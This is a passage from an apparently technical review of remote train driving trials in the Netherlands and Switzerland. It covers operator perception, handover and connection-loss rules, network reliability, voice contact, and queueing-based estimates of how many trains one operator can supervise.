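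The Swiss researchers set specific tasks and decided in advance what counted as success, which makes their results more informative about what operators can do. Ordinary driving, stopping at a buffer stop and approaching another vehicle as if to couple to it succeeded in 91 to 97% of cases. The operators had to stop within a metre of the buffer stop. When they stopped without help, they were 1.8 metres away on average and never more than 4.6 metres away, and they often crept forward in several steps. The driver in the cab braked for them three times at the buffer stop and once when they approached another vehicle, each time during the operator's first session.

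Size and contrast strongly affected how well the operators noticed things on or beside the track. The table gives the results from Dreßler and colleagues and from Rappo and colleagues.

| Object | Noticed in time | Average distance when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Orange safety vest on a stake, in place of a person | 100% | 122 m |
| Red stop board on the track | 100% | 106 m |
| Shunting signal unexpectedly at stop | 100% | 89 m |
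| Drag shoe on the rail | 22% | 43 m |

A drag shoe is a metal wedge that staff put on the rail to keep parked vehicles from rolling away. Participants found it in 25% of cases by day and 17% at night. Rappo and colleagues write that these figures come from 24 drivers who took part in both sessions, but their schedule lists only 12 such drivers. The percentages therefore probably represent three drivers by day and two at night, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The night session always came second, so practice may also have offset the effect of darkness.

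Usually, the driver in the cab braked before the operator had noticed the shoe. Some operators might have spotted it a moment later, but probably too late. A vehicle with the Dutch train's brakes needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 km/h, allowing three seconds for the delay and the operator's reaction. The operators who did notice the shoe saw it at only 43 metres on average. Operators noticed the orange vest every time, but this is reassuring only about the safety of people who wear one.

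Operators also had trouble knowing where the locomotive was. A driver usually knows the position from having walked or driven there, but a remote operator takes over a vehicle that may be anywhere in the yard. When asked where the locomotive was, participants named the right track or signal only 65% of the time. Half of them had a live diagram of the yard showing the occupied tracks and the routes set for trains, but it did not help. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 72% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps operators could see which tracks were occupied but still could not tell which vehicle was theirs.

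Mistaking the locomotive's position can be dangerous. An operator who cannot see the relevant signal must tell the traffic controller where the locomotive is and ask for permission to move. Rappo and colleagues warn that the controller may confirm a wrong position because another vehicle is standing there. The operator could then set off with permission meant for a different track.

The participants rated the system's usability at 64 out of 100, slightly below the usual average of 68, with individual scores from 35 to 87.5. Their overall workload was moderate and mostly mental. They found every group of tasks harder than on the locomotive. About half estimated that they drove more slowly than they would have in the cab, some by as much as 50%, but nobody timed the same movements with a driver on board. If these estimates are roughly right, remote shunting could still save time where drivers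 have a long way to travel to the yard, but not where they are already there.

### Latency or picture quality

The two trials differed in most respects, as the table shows.

| | Dutch trial | Swiss trial |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Passenger train | Locomotive without wagons |
| Top speed | 125 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Usual latency | 150 to 200 ms | About 500 ms |
| Distance covered during the latency at top speed | 5 to 7 m | About 4 m |
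| Operators | A different beginner each day | 24 drivers, 12 of them in two sessions |
| Main difficulties | Signal colours, speed and stopping points | Small objects, and the locomotive's position |

The Dutch latency was much shorter. The engineers chose industrial cameras because they respond quickly, and this saved a fraction of a second. But these cameras tend to handle strong contrasts between light and dark less well, and their colours are harder to get right, which made it harder to tell red from yellow.

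At 125 km/h, giving up picture quality to reduce latency seems a poor trade. The train travels only 3.5 metres in an extra 100 ms, so a better picture would more than make up for that delay if it let the operator recognise a signal even 20 metres earlier. In a small experiment during the trial, the safety driver and the operator each called out the colour of a signal as soon as they were sure of it, and the safety driver did so earlier. Braakman and colleagues do not report how many metres earlier, a figure that would help to decide how much latency to accept for a better picture. For close manoeuvres in a yard, a short and steady delay matters more, though Rappo and colleagues warn against reducing it below 500 ms at the expense of the picture.

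### What better equipment could fix

Cameras with more accurate colours and a wider range between light and dark would solve much of the signal problem, and a different exposure setting might remove the flicker. ETCS would largely remove the need to read signals, but no Dutch yard has it, and NS would most like to use remote driving in yards.

A sharper picture would help operators see drag shoes and the position of switches, which participants in Zurich also struggled to see at night. Rappo and colleagues want operators to be able to see both from 100 metres away at up to 30 km/h. Sharper pictures need more data, which a busy mobile network may deliver late. One answer is to send the central view in full detail while the vehicle is moving and the side views only when it is standing still. Some participants suggested painting the drag shoes a bright colour, which would be cheaper.

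Extra cameras could cover the sides and rear, but somebody has to keep them clean. On the Dutch train, wipers cleaned the glass in front of some cameras, but the coupler camera was outside and had no cleaning equipment. Albers and colleagues recommend that the system constantly check for dirt. An operator may not notice dirt that builds up slowly, and an unattended train has no staff aboard to wipe it off.

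Operators driving by video cannot feel the train accelerate. During the trial, SBB moved the speed to the middle of the main screen and showed it in tenths of a kilometre per hour, so that operators could notice small changes without looking down. Dreßler and colleagues mention an experiment with remotely driven road vehicles in which a vibrating seat helped people to judge their speed, and engine noise helped further. In the TELLi project, Michel and colleagues suggest a lever that pushes back harder the further the train's speed is from the speed the operator has requested. They argue that a desk should engage several senses, because the operator's vision is already overloaded. This is plausible, but nobody had driven a train from their desk when they wrote.

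Automation could take over some of what people do badly by video. A speed limiter would have prevented the speed of 132 km/h, and distance sensors could help at buffer stops. Rappo and colleagues also recommend automatic detection of signals and obstacles wherever remote driving is a regular job. However, an operator who takes over because the obstacle detection has failed may not have that help.

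### What the trials left out

Neither railway measured how well drivers did the same tasks from the cab, as Albers and colleagues acknowledge. Drivers on board may also overlook some drag shoes, and they sometimes misread signals. The trials therefore show that remote driving has particular weaknesses, but not how much more dangerous it is than ordinary driving. A fair test would have the same drivers do the same tasks remotely and from the cab, in random order.

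There is also little evidence on how alert remote drivers stay during long shifts, including at night. Braakman and colleagues state that their trial could not show how remote driving affects alertness, and call for more research, particularly on drives longer than ten minutes. In Zurich, participants' sleepiness rose only from 2.8 to 3.6 on a nine-point scale, but each session was a series of short, varied tasks with researchers in the room.

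The researchers also did not deliberately create emergencies or equipment failures. The weather was mostly dry, with no snow or fog, and the Swiss locomotive pulled no wagons. Wagons would make it slower to respond to the brakes, adding to any delay in the video. Operators also knew that somebody in the cab would brake if they made a mistake. This may have made some of them bolder, although most drove cautiously.

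Practice should reduce some of the errors. The four Swiss interventions at buffer stops and other vehicles all happened in first sessions, and the Dutch operators got better at stopping as the day went on. Dreßler and colleagues doubt that experience alone can make up for the limited view or the difficulty of judging speed, distance and gradients. They are probably right, since practice will not help an operator see a drag shoe that is too small to make out on the screen.

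Depots are an easier place to start. In January 2026, Deutsche Bahn and Alstom announced that they had driven a Munich S-Bahn train remotely on a depot track, the first such test with a commuter train in Germany. They installed the control centre, the equipment on the train and a local 5G network in four months (Higgins, 2026, *Deutsche Bahn And Alstom Complete First Remote Driven Commuter Train Depot Trial*). On a private network, the train does not have to share capacity with the public's phones, as the Dutch train did when a festival near Enschede overloaded the mobile network. Deutsche Bahn expects remote shunting to reduce staff workload and speed up work in the depot. Higgins gives no figures for latency or errors and does not compare remote shunting with ordinary shunting. The Swiss participants' experience suggests that the remote movements themselves may well be slower.

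## Handing over control and losing the connection

Some test trains now take commands from automation, a remote operator and a driver in the cab, so they need strict rules about who has control. If two people think they have it, one may release the brakes while the other believes the train is secure. The train also has to stop by itself if nobody has control.

### From request to release

Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling*, set out the rules under which the Dutch test train accepted commands from Utrecht. A handover has six steps:

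1. Request: the operator logs in at the desk, selects a train and asks for control.
2. Identity: the system checks that the request comes from the real control centre and that this operator has permission to drive.
3. Nobody else in control: the system refuses the request if a driver on the train has control.
4. Link: the connection has to be working properly.
5. Grant: the train starts to obey the desk.
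6. Release: the operator gives up control, or a driver on board takes it by inserting the cab key.

The third check covers only a driver on the train. That was enough for a trial with one desk, but a control centre with 15 desks must also prevent two operators from taking control of the same train.

In Zurich, the remote operator could not choose a direction or release the parking brake until the driver in the cab had pressed an illuminated button. The operator then tested the brakes from the desk before the locomotive moved. Such a test seems a useful addition to any handover at a standstill, because a link check shows only that messages arrive, not that the vehicle acts on them.

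Rappo and colleagues recommend that remote operation end only once the parking brake is on. The brake must be strong enough to hold the train on the gradient, because nobody is there to put a drag shoe under a wheel.

Engineers can miss gaps in the rules for handing over control when they write them in ordinary language. *ATO Onboard and Remote Supervision & Control strict formal model demonstrator* (Funke, 2026) describes how the freight company DB Cargo modelled the changes between manual driving, remote operation and GoA4 as exact sequences of messages. In one example, a driver boards an automatic train to drive it by hand. Funke first had to propose a definition of remote train operation because the industry had no common one. The models are unverified illustrations, but the method could expose a state in which two people have control, or nobody does, before a train reaches it.

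### Who overrides whom

In the Dutch trial, the train protection system had priority over the safety driver on board, who had priority over the remote operator. If the safety driver moved a brake lever in the cab, the train did not respond to commands from the remote operator's desk. The engineers did not change the wiring of the emergency brake button, and they checked it after every change to the circuits or the control software, so that a fault in the new equipment could not disable the button.

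Braakman and colleagues rank the driver on board above the operator because the driver has the better view and can act fastest, and because the connection may fail. They intend this order to last until engineers have fully validated the video and command links.

On a train with no staff, the cab is usually empty but still has its levers. A technician who climbs in to repair something may be in danger, so they should still be able to stop the train. It is less clear that anyone who enters the cab should be able to drive the train away. A sensible rule for unattended trains might let several people brake but only one apply power.

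### From GoA4 to remote driving

NS and CAF also tested whether a remote operator could take over from the automation. While the train drove itself, the operator's desk was in a mode that allowed only watching and braking. To drive, the operator had to switch the desk to a second mode, and did so only after the train had stopped.

Braakman and colleagues report that operators successfully took over from automatic running in two situations. Either the operator braked, which interrupted the automatic journey, or the train had stopped by itself after losing a condition for automatic running, such as a valid position. Each time, the operator changed modes and drove on. The operators had already driven this train remotely in the earlier trial. The paper does not give the number of attempts or how long they took. A railway planning a control centre would need those times to estimate how long a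 failed train would block the line.

Changing modes at a standstill delays the train, but it lets the operator look at the signals, check the train's position and read the alarms before moving. This avoids a problem seen in cars, where people who take over from the automation while moving often brake and steer less precisely at first because they have not yet understood the situation. If something goes wrong while the train is moving, the operator can still brake.

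A stopped freight train may be hundreds of metres long and block everything behind it. *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (Funke, Haber and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats remote driving as a necessary part of GoA4 freight. One supervisor may watch several trains, but when one has a problem, a specific remote driver takes control of it and brings it to the next depot, possibly at reduced speed. ETCS still enforces the limits during the handover.

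### When the connection fails

Once the operator is driving, the train must quickly detect a lost connection. In the Dutch system, the control centre keeps updating a message called a life signal. If the train receives no update for two seconds, it discards the operator's commands and applies the full service brake. It keeps braking until it has stopped, then applies the parking brake and deactivates the cab. The train also brakes if the network delay rises above two seconds.

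At 125 km/h, the train travels 69 metres during those two seconds. Braking at 1.1 metres per second squared takes another 548 metres. In total, the train takes 34 seconds and about 620 metres to stop. The table gives the same calculation for lower speeds.

| Speed | In the first 2 seconds | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 32 m | 48 m |
| 80 km/h | 44 m | 224 m | 269 m |
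| 125 km/h | 69 m | 548 m | 617 m |

These are minimum distances, because brakes take a moment to build up force. If slippery rails reduced the deceleration to 0.6 metres per second squared, the train would need about 1,070 metres to stop from 125 km/h. Automatic train protection still guards against collisions with other trains during this time, but nobody is watching for a person on the track.

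After one second without a connection, the Swiss locomotive cut the traction and sounded an alarm in the cab. If the connection did not return within three seconds, it applied the service brake. Rappo and colleagues do not specify whether the three seconds start when the connection fails or one second later, when the locomotive detects the failure. At 30 km/h, the locomotive would travel 25 metres before braking in the first case and 33 metres in the second. At 125 km/h, it would travel 104 or 139 metres, which would be hard to justify.

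A shorter limit would stop the train sooner but also more often. The Dutch video delay occasionally reached 1.2 seconds, so a limit of one second could have caused full braking each time. The Swiss approach of cutting traction first avoids some needless stops, and it prevents a locomotive from accelerating towards a buffer stop while its operator cannot see. However, a train already running at 125 km/h hardly slows down when traction is cut.

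The two-second limit also means that the train does not brake when the picture is 1.5 seconds old, even though at full speed the operator is then seeing the view from 52 metres back. The Swiss desk displayed a red warning when the delay was too long, and the operator had to tell the staff on the locomotive. With no staff on board, the system would need to respond to such a delay by itself, perhaps by lowering the speed limit.

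The railways also chose different rules for restoring control. If the Swiss connection returned within three seconds, the traction lever immediately controlled the locomotive again. After a longer loss, the operator could control the Dutch train from the desk again only when the traction and brake lever was at zero, so that the train could not suddenly set off. The Dutch rule is safer for a train that has stopped, because somebody may have walked in front of it.

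Neither rule would necessarily suit a long freight train. Funke and colleagues explain that its air brakes act with a significant delay along the train, and the locomotive must reduce traction gradually to keep the wagons from running into each other. Liquid in tank wagons can also surge when the train brakes. The Swiss trial ran without wagons, so it could not show what an abrupt loss of traction would do to them. Rappo and colleagues also left deliberate tests of a poor connection for later.

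### The festival near Enschede

On one weekend test day, the Dutch train kept losing its connection at the same place. The team eventually discovered a music festival with 17,500 visitors next to the test location. The visitors' phones used the same public mobile network as the train and overloaded it, which made remote driving impossible.

The network worked well for most of the trial. In one other case, the train lost contact for a few seconds and braked automatically, and CAF's engineers sometimes had to reset the connection. But a railway has to expect more crowds like the festival's. They also gather at football matches, at city celebrations and on platforms during major delays, when the railway may need remote driving most.

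Braakman and colleagues conclude that remote driving needs bandwidth with priority over other users, and suggest investigating network slicing. With slicing, a mobile operator divides one physical network into several virtual ones and can reserve capacity for each. The train's video would no longer compete with the visitors' phones. The railway would still depend on the operator's masts and contract terms.

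The Future Railway Mobile Communication System (FRMCS) is the planned successor to GSM-R, the radio system that European drivers and traffic controllers use for calls. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes FRMCS as an emerging 5G system for voice and data. It would give railways their own network, separate from public traffic, and could carry much more data than GSM-R.

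Even so, trains would compete with each other for network capacity. The Dutch train sent up to four video streams. If a fault stopped ten automated trains near one station, ten operators might need video through the same few masts at once. Reserved capacity therefore has to cover the worst disruption the railway expects to manage remotely.

Reservations don't help if a mast loses power or the train's antenna breaks. A second, independent network would help with a failed mast, provided the train can switch networks without interrupting the video. Rappo and colleagues recommend this kind of switching, with a warning to the operator if the switch fails. Braakman and colleagues also suggest detecting a deteriorating network early and temporarily lowering the speed limit. Slowing from 125 to 80 km/h before the connection fails would shorten the stopping distance from 617 to 269 metres.

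### Where a train should not stop

Stopping is usually the right response when nobody can see the track. But passengers may find it hard to leave a train in a tunnel or on a bridge, and a train stopped on a level crossing blocks the road, which could delay an ambulance. If a train is on fire in a tunnel, it is often better for it to continue to the exit or a station than to stop in the smoke.

The Dutch and Swiss rules make no exception for such places, so where the train stops depends on where the connection failed. At 125 km/h, an 80-metre train would stop across a level crossing if it lost its connection between about 540 and 620 metres before the road. If the train always ran at full speed on the Dutch test line and the connection was equally likely to fail anywhere, about 3% of these stops would block one of the line's three level crossings.

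The rule can also strand a train where radio coverage is poor. At low speed, the train stops within about 50 metres, probably still inside the area with no signal. The operator then cannot reconnect, and the train stays put until coverage returns or somebody arrives with a cab key.

A railway can avoid some of these stops by planning ahead. NS mapped the network delay along its test line, and a railway could use such a map to find weak spots near tunnels, bridges and crossings. It could then improve the coverage there or require remotely driven trains to pass slowly. It could also hold a train outside a tunnel until the connection is good and the track beyond the exit is free.

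A train that drives itself has more options when the connection fails than one driven remotely. The Dutch train's four conditions for automatic running did not include a connection to Utrecht. Its train protection and obstacle detection were on board, so it could apparently have continued under ATO if it had lost only its link to the supervising operator. For such a train, continuing to the next station is often safer than stopping at once, although nobody can help if something else goes wrong on the way.

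In principle, a remotely driven train that loses its connection could also switch to automatic driving and continue slowly to a better stopping place. But an operator often drives remotely because the automation has failed, so this fallback may be unavailable. Japan's GoA2.5 trains can use ATO to leave a bad stopping place, but only if an attendant on board enters the commands.

Stopping is still the best default for a remotely driven train that has no working obstacle detection and loses its connection. Stopping is much less dangerous for an empty train in a yard, where there is nobody to evacuate, than for a passenger train in a long tunnel.

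### Reliable voice contact

During the Dutch trial, calls from the traffic controller reached the cab but not the remote operator's desk. The people in Utrecht talked to the staff on the train through Microsoft Teams. This was one reason a driver had to stay on board.

Funke and colleagues consider it unacceptable to remove that driver until the controller can always reach a remote operator who is able to act. Under the Dutch procedure, a controller who learns of children on the track sends an alarm to trains in the area, sets signals back to stop if necessary and prevents the system from setting new routes. The alarm goes out according to the trains' positions, and an operator 120 kilometres away is outside that area, so the system has to forward the alarm to the right desk.

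Funke and colleagues set several requirements for this contact:

- A remote operator always answers the controller's calls and responds consistently to alarms.
- The controller calls or alerts the train in the usual way, without having to know who is driving it.
- The operator can always reach the controller.
- On a passenger train, the operator and the attendant can always reach each other, and passengers can talk to the operator.
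- Engineers check the sound quality and the delay of any technical solution.

A train at 125 km/h travels another 35 metres for every second that an alarm takes to reach the operator. Voice calls should have a route that does not depend on the video link. Otherwise, network congestion during a festival could cut both at once, leaving the operator unable to tell the controller where the train had stopped.

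These requirements apply while somebody is driving the train remotely. Funke and colleagues leave out GoA4 because a train that drives itself has no remote driver, though it may have a supervisor. The controller may still need to call that train just as urgently. A railway that runs GoA4 trains therefore has to decide who answers, and that person needs to be able to stop the train.

### What else has to replace the driver

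Voice contact is one of eight functions that Funke and colleagues consider the minimum for driving empty passenger trains remotely without a driver on board. The table compares these functions with the equipment in the Dutch trial.

| Function at the remote desk | In the Dutch trial |
|---|---|
| Display of the national train protection system | Yes |
| Traction and brake controls | Yes |
| The train's location | Yes |
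| Camera pictures | Yes |
| Contact with staff on the train | Yes, by video call |
| Safety calls with the traffic controller | No |
| Remote use of the ETCS display | Partly |
| Safe data link, with automatic emergency braking if it fails | Partly, with the full service brake |

Even with all eight, local staff would still prepare the train and couple or uncouple it. Funke and colleagues want remote operators to use the ETCS display even where an older national system protects the trains, partly to avoid the cost of having suppliers build a remote version of each national display.

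The business case depends on this list, because remote driving saves work only when nobody has to stay on the train. The trial needed more staff than ordinary shunting because it had both a safety driver on board and an operator at the desk.

But the eight functions do not cover everything the safety driver did. The safety driver twice stepped in when an operator misjudged a signal, and also handled the dead man's device. Elsewhere in the same paper, Funke and colleagues include a check on the remote operator's alertness among the functions for driving an empty train to its first platform. That check belongs on the minimum list too, because if an operator faints while the connection is working, the life signal may continue and the train may not brake.

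### Protection against intruders

Engineers usually design railway equipment to stop the train when a random fault occurs. Athar and colleagues argue that connected trains must also withstand attackers who send false but plausible information. An attacker might try to take control of a train, mislead its operator or make many trains stop. False radio commands stopped trains in Poland in 2023. Even without a collision, stopping trains can do serious harm by paralysing a network and stranding passengers.

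Because their train used a public mobile network, the Dutch engineers encrypted the connection so that outsiders could not read the commands, and had the train and the control centre verify each other's identities. They also kept the connection separate from the train's internal control network, so that an intruder who broke into the connection would not automatically reach the brakes. Braakman and colleagues do not report any independent attempt to breach these measures, and Rappo and colleagues leave cybersecurity for future work.

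Security can conflict with keeping trains moving. If an identity check fails because of an administrative error, a qualified operator cannot take over a stranded train. Railways therefore need a backup procedure that is no easier to misuse than the normal one.

Restarting after a suspected attack also needs different rules from restarting after a gap in coverage. The operator can control the Dutch train again once the connection has returned and the lever is at zero. That is reasonable after a festival has overloaded the network, but if somebody may have tampered with the connection, staff should first confirm that they can trust it.

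## How many trains one operator can supervise

A driverless train that has stopped and called for help stays where it is until an operator is free. The wait depends largely on how many trains each operator supervises, which also determines how much the railway saves on staff. Suppose 100 trains now have 100 drivers. A control centre needs 25 operators if each supervises four trains, ten if each supervises ten, and two if each supervises 50. Going from four trains per operator to ten means 15 fewer people on duty, while going from 50 to 100 means only one fewer. Waiting times, however, grow fastest at the highest ratios. A railway therefore gives up little of the saving by staffing its control centre generously, and passengers are less likely to fall ill or climb out onto the track before an operator answers.

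### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working well enough without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the formula as

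machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a train runs for 50 hours between calls and each call takes 15 minutes. While the first train runs by itself, the operator can help 200 others in turn, so the formula allows 201 trains. The 50 hours are invented, but 15 minutes is realistic, since Naumann and Adam expect most takeovers with their tablet to last 10 to 20 minutes.

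The result holds only if calls never overlap and the operator switches between them instantly, without ever taking a break. The formula also ignores false alarms, as *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first left simulated robots alone and timed how long they kept making progress. This overestimated neglect time in actual use, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it. A railway that relies on fault statistics could overestimate it in the same way if its operators check on trains that have not sent an alert. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also considers the older fan-out models too optimistic, because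 they mix up what the machine can do with how the person behaves.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. They tested this in a simulation where one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator intervened, the number fell by 36%. That arrangement is the closest to remote supervision of trains. But a train that sounds an alarm should lose less time to an inattentive operator, so the percentages may not apply to railways.

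### Random calls

On a hypothetical railway with 100 trains, each train needs an operator's help at random times, on average once every 50 hours and for 15 minutes. The control centre therefore receives an average of two requests an hour, which together take 30 minutes to handle. One operator would be busy only half the time, and seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

But a train that calls while the operator is busy has to wait. For one operator, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

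W = sb/(1 − b)

where s is the average length of a call and b the share of the time that the operator is busy. With s = 15 minutes and b = 0.5, the average wait is 15 minutes. A second operator cuts it to about 1 minute, because a train then waits only if both are busy.

| Trains | Share of time one operator is busy | Average wait with one operator | Average wait with two operators |
|---|---|---|---|
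| 50 | 25% | 5 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 100 | 50% | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| 140 | 70% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

These figures assume that some calls are much longer than others. If every call took exactly 15 minutes, the wait with one operator and 100 trains would be half as long. The calculation also slightly overstates the waits, because it ignores that a train already waiting cannot call again. With this corrected, one operator with 201 trains would be busy about 95% of the time, about 11 trains would be standing still at any moment, and the average wait would exceed two and a half hours. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so an operator this busy might also take longer on each call.

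False alarms use up capacity quickly. If each train ran 400 kilometres a day and stopped needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, the centre would receive 40 false calls a day on top of 48 genuine ones. If the false calls also took 15 minutes each, the average wait with one operator would rise from about 15 minutes to more than an hour.

The size of the control centre matters as well as the ratio of trains to operators. Four operators who share 400 trains each have the same workload as one operator with 100, but the average wait is only 1.3 minutes because all four are seldom busy at once. This supports the preference of the drivers and traffic controllers in DLR's workshop, who wanted several operators to share an area as far as their route knowledge allows.

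### When many trains stop together

If 20 of the 100 trains stop at the same moment and each needs 15 minutes of help, two operators can help the first pair immediately and the second pair after 15 minutes. The last pair waits 2 hours 15 minutes, and the average wait is more than an hour. During that time, about four other trains would probably need help for unrelated reasons.

Many failures affect several trains at once, so 20 calls within the same hour should come more often than the once in about two billion years expected if trains called independently. A storm can bring down trees on several lines, and a power failure can stop every train on a section. A software fault may appear in a whole fleet on the same morning, because the trains all run the same program. Mobile network problems can also affect several trains. Besides the festival near Enschede, Albers and colleagues list heavy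 cloud and passing double-decker trains full of rush-hour passengers among the conditions that affected the Dutch train's connection.

Even trains without faults may need attention, because staff have to release each one after a general shutdown of the automatic service.

The predictions for robot teams in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, rely on certain assumptions of independence. A railway cannot safely make these assumptions when deciding how many operators to employ. If 20 trains stopped together every ten hours and none called at other times, the centre would still receive an average of two calls an hour. But with two operators, the average wait would be more than an hour, compared with one minute if the calls were independent.

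*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) similarly finds that, in remote assistance for autonomous vehicles, the number of jobs arriving together affects performance more than how often they arrive. Its batches are several tasks from one vehicle rather than calls from several vehicles, but both overload operators in the same way.

The railway would need seven operators to start helping all 20 trains within 30 minutes. In an ordinary hour, they would have only 30 minutes of work in total. The number of operators should therefore depend on the largest shared failure that the railway wants to manage remotely. If the failure also cuts the connection, extra operators cannot help, and the railway needs people who can reach the trains.

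### Moving from train to train

The operator spends part of each call working out what has happened. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a machine, re-establishing its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. The first two parts are likely to grow with the number of machines. For a train, the operator has to find out where it is, what has failed, what is around it and what the traffic controller has authorised. If finding this out added five minutes to each call in the example with 100 trains, the average wait with one operator would rise from 15 minutes to 40.

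*Tele-Tf* (German shorthand for a remote train driver; Thomas-Friedrich, Schöne and Mühl, 2024) suggests that operators finish with one train before taking the next, even if they have to wait for permission to move. They then have to get to know each situation only once and are less likely to confuse two trains, but they lose the time spent waiting. If five of the 15 minutes per train were waiting, operators who used those minutes for another train could reach the last two of the 20 trains after 90 minutes instead of 135. The rule still seems right, because a command sent to the wrong train could be fatal, but a traffic controller who answers quickly would save much of that time.

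Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues also recommend that a request for help reach the operator as early as possible and show what has happened, how critical it is, its priority and how long it will probably take. An early warning of an overheating axle bearing, for example, may let the operator act before the train has to stop.

When many trains need help at once, operators can use the expected duration of each job to decide which to take first. Suppose ten of the 20 trains need 5 minutes each and the other ten need 25. The average wait is 43 minutes if the two operators take the short jobs first, and 93 minutes if they take the long ones first. But a fire, an injured passenger or a train in a tunnel has to come before any quick job. The track also limits the choice, because the second train in a queue cannot move until the one in front has gone. A ranking based only on alarms may not account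 for this, which is a good reason to let operators change the order the system suggests.

### Quiet shifts

With two operators for 100 trains, each operator is busy for about two hours of an eight-hour shift. With seven, each is busy for about 34 minutes. Long quiet periods dull attention in a control room much as they do in a GoA2 cab, and the first call after several quiet hours may be about a serious failure.

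DLR proposes giving operators other work between calls. Quante, Dreßler and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Tf*, asked 64 train drivers and 34 traffic controllers which tasks they would like to do. The most popular were helping colleagues with specific questions, training others, improving their own skills and driving trains on ordinary journeys. The least popular was providing customer information. The respondents were also lukewarm about unpredictable work and interruptions, so Quante and colleagues suggest setting aside fixed periods for the other tasks.

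This could also solve much of the staffing problem. Seven qualified people would be available in a storm without spending the rest of the year waiting for one. However, their other work must be easy to interrupt and should not become urgent when the trains need help. Helping the train company's dispatchers would be a poor choice, since a storm that stops 20 trains also overwhelms them. Simulator practice is better because an operator can drop it immediately, provided the screen makes clear which trains are real.

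### Ratios in plans and working control centres

Railways do not yet have a tested ratio of trains to operators. In the Dutch and Swiss trials, each operator had only one train. Quante and colleagues want further studies at a simulated workplace to find out how large an operator's area can be and how long a shift can last.

The developers of Moscow's driverless train intend one operator to watch up to four trains. If those trains needed help as rarely as the ones in the example, the four together would need it once every 12.5 hours, and many operators would work a whole shift without helping one. A ratio of four to one makes sense if the trains need help much more often, or if the railway wants someone to watch them continuously.

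The number of trains one operator can supervise also depends on how a railway divides the job. Naumann, Petersen and colleagues (2026) describe two designs in *Neue Arbeitsplätze im automatisierten Bahnverkehr*. In DLR's original concept, one operator is responsible for all the trains in an area and drives any that need help. The German freight project ATO-Cargo splits the job between a supervisor, who watches the fleet, and operators at another desk, who each take over one train at a time.

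The freight project's design needs two ratios, one for supervisors and one for operators. One advantage is that somebody keeps watching the fleet while an operator is driving, but a single supervisor could become a bottleneck if 20 trains stopped at once. Train drivers and human-factors specialists have tried clickable prototypes of both desks, but these tests looked at how easy the desks were to use.

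The mining company Rio Tinto has much more experience of automatic trains in regular service. It runs about 200 locomotives on its railway in Western Australia. A typical 800-kilometre round trip takes around 40 hours, including loading and unloading. On-board cameras allow constant monitoring from an operations centre in Perth. The number of trains per operator can't be calculated from the number of locomotives alone, because it also depends on how many trains are running and how many people are on shift. Even if the ratio were known, a commuter line could not simply copy it, because a private ore railway has no passengers to look after.

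A railway could use simulation to estimate how many trains one operator can supervise on its own line. *An Agent-Based discrete event simulation of teleoperated driving in freight Transport* explores the trade-off between the number of operators and the quality of service for lorries. A simulation for trains would need realistic fault records and failures that affect several trains at once, because a model that treats all calls for help as independent would underestimate the number of operators needed.

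### Time savings in four Dutch yards

Remote driving can save staff time even if each operator drives only one train at a time. Automation saves Rio Tinto almost 1.5 million kilometres a year of road travel taking drivers to and from trains. Albers and colleagues estimated the time saved on one movement in each of four Dutch yards, where drivers often walk or take a taxi. Two of the yards have hand-set switches, so their estimates include a second person on site.

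| Yard | Staff time with a driver on board | Staff time with remote driving | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enschede | 19.5 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 38.5% |
| Groningen | 45.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes | 72.9% |
| Utrecht Cartesiusweg (manual switches) | 26.4 minutes | 25.5 minutes | 3.4% |
| Lelystad (manual switches) | 45.4 minutes | 29.4 minutes | 35.0% |

The average saving is 37.5%, but it depends heavily on assumed taxi delays. The Groningen and Lelystad estimates each include a taxi ride with 15 minutes added for traffic and a late taxi. Without those 15 minutes, the saving would fall from 73% to 60% at Groningen and from 35% to 3% at Lelystad, and the average would be about 26%. Some allowance is reasonable because drivers have to wait for taxis, but a railway should measure these waits before relying on the result.

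Albers and colleagues also assume that remote driving is as fast as driving from the cab, but some participants in the Swiss trial thought they had driven up to 50% more slowly. At half the speed, the saving at Enschede would shrink from 38% to about 7%. The estimates also count preparing the train as the remote driver's work. Funke and colleagues expect that local staff will have to do this, in which case someone would still have to walk to the train.

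In some cases, remote driving could require more staff:

- A yard with manual switches needs two people for a job that one driver did before, even if their combined working time is shorter.
- A yard that handles both remotely driven and ordinary trains may need both kinds of driver on duty.
- Remote operators may need extra breaks from working at a screen.
- Stranded trains and faulty couplers, which the estimates leave out, may need additional people on call.

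Shorter jobs do not automatically reduce the number of people on a shift either. Albers and colleagues give the example of an employee whose four hours of productive work shrink to three. The railway saves money only if it can fill the free hour or combine shifts. That should be easier in a control centre than in a remote yard, because the operator's next train can be in another town. Albers and colleagues strongly advise against drawing definite conclusions from four examples. The most promising yards are those like Groningen, where drivers have a long journey and nobody has to set the switches by hand.

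## Recovering a stopped train with no staff on board

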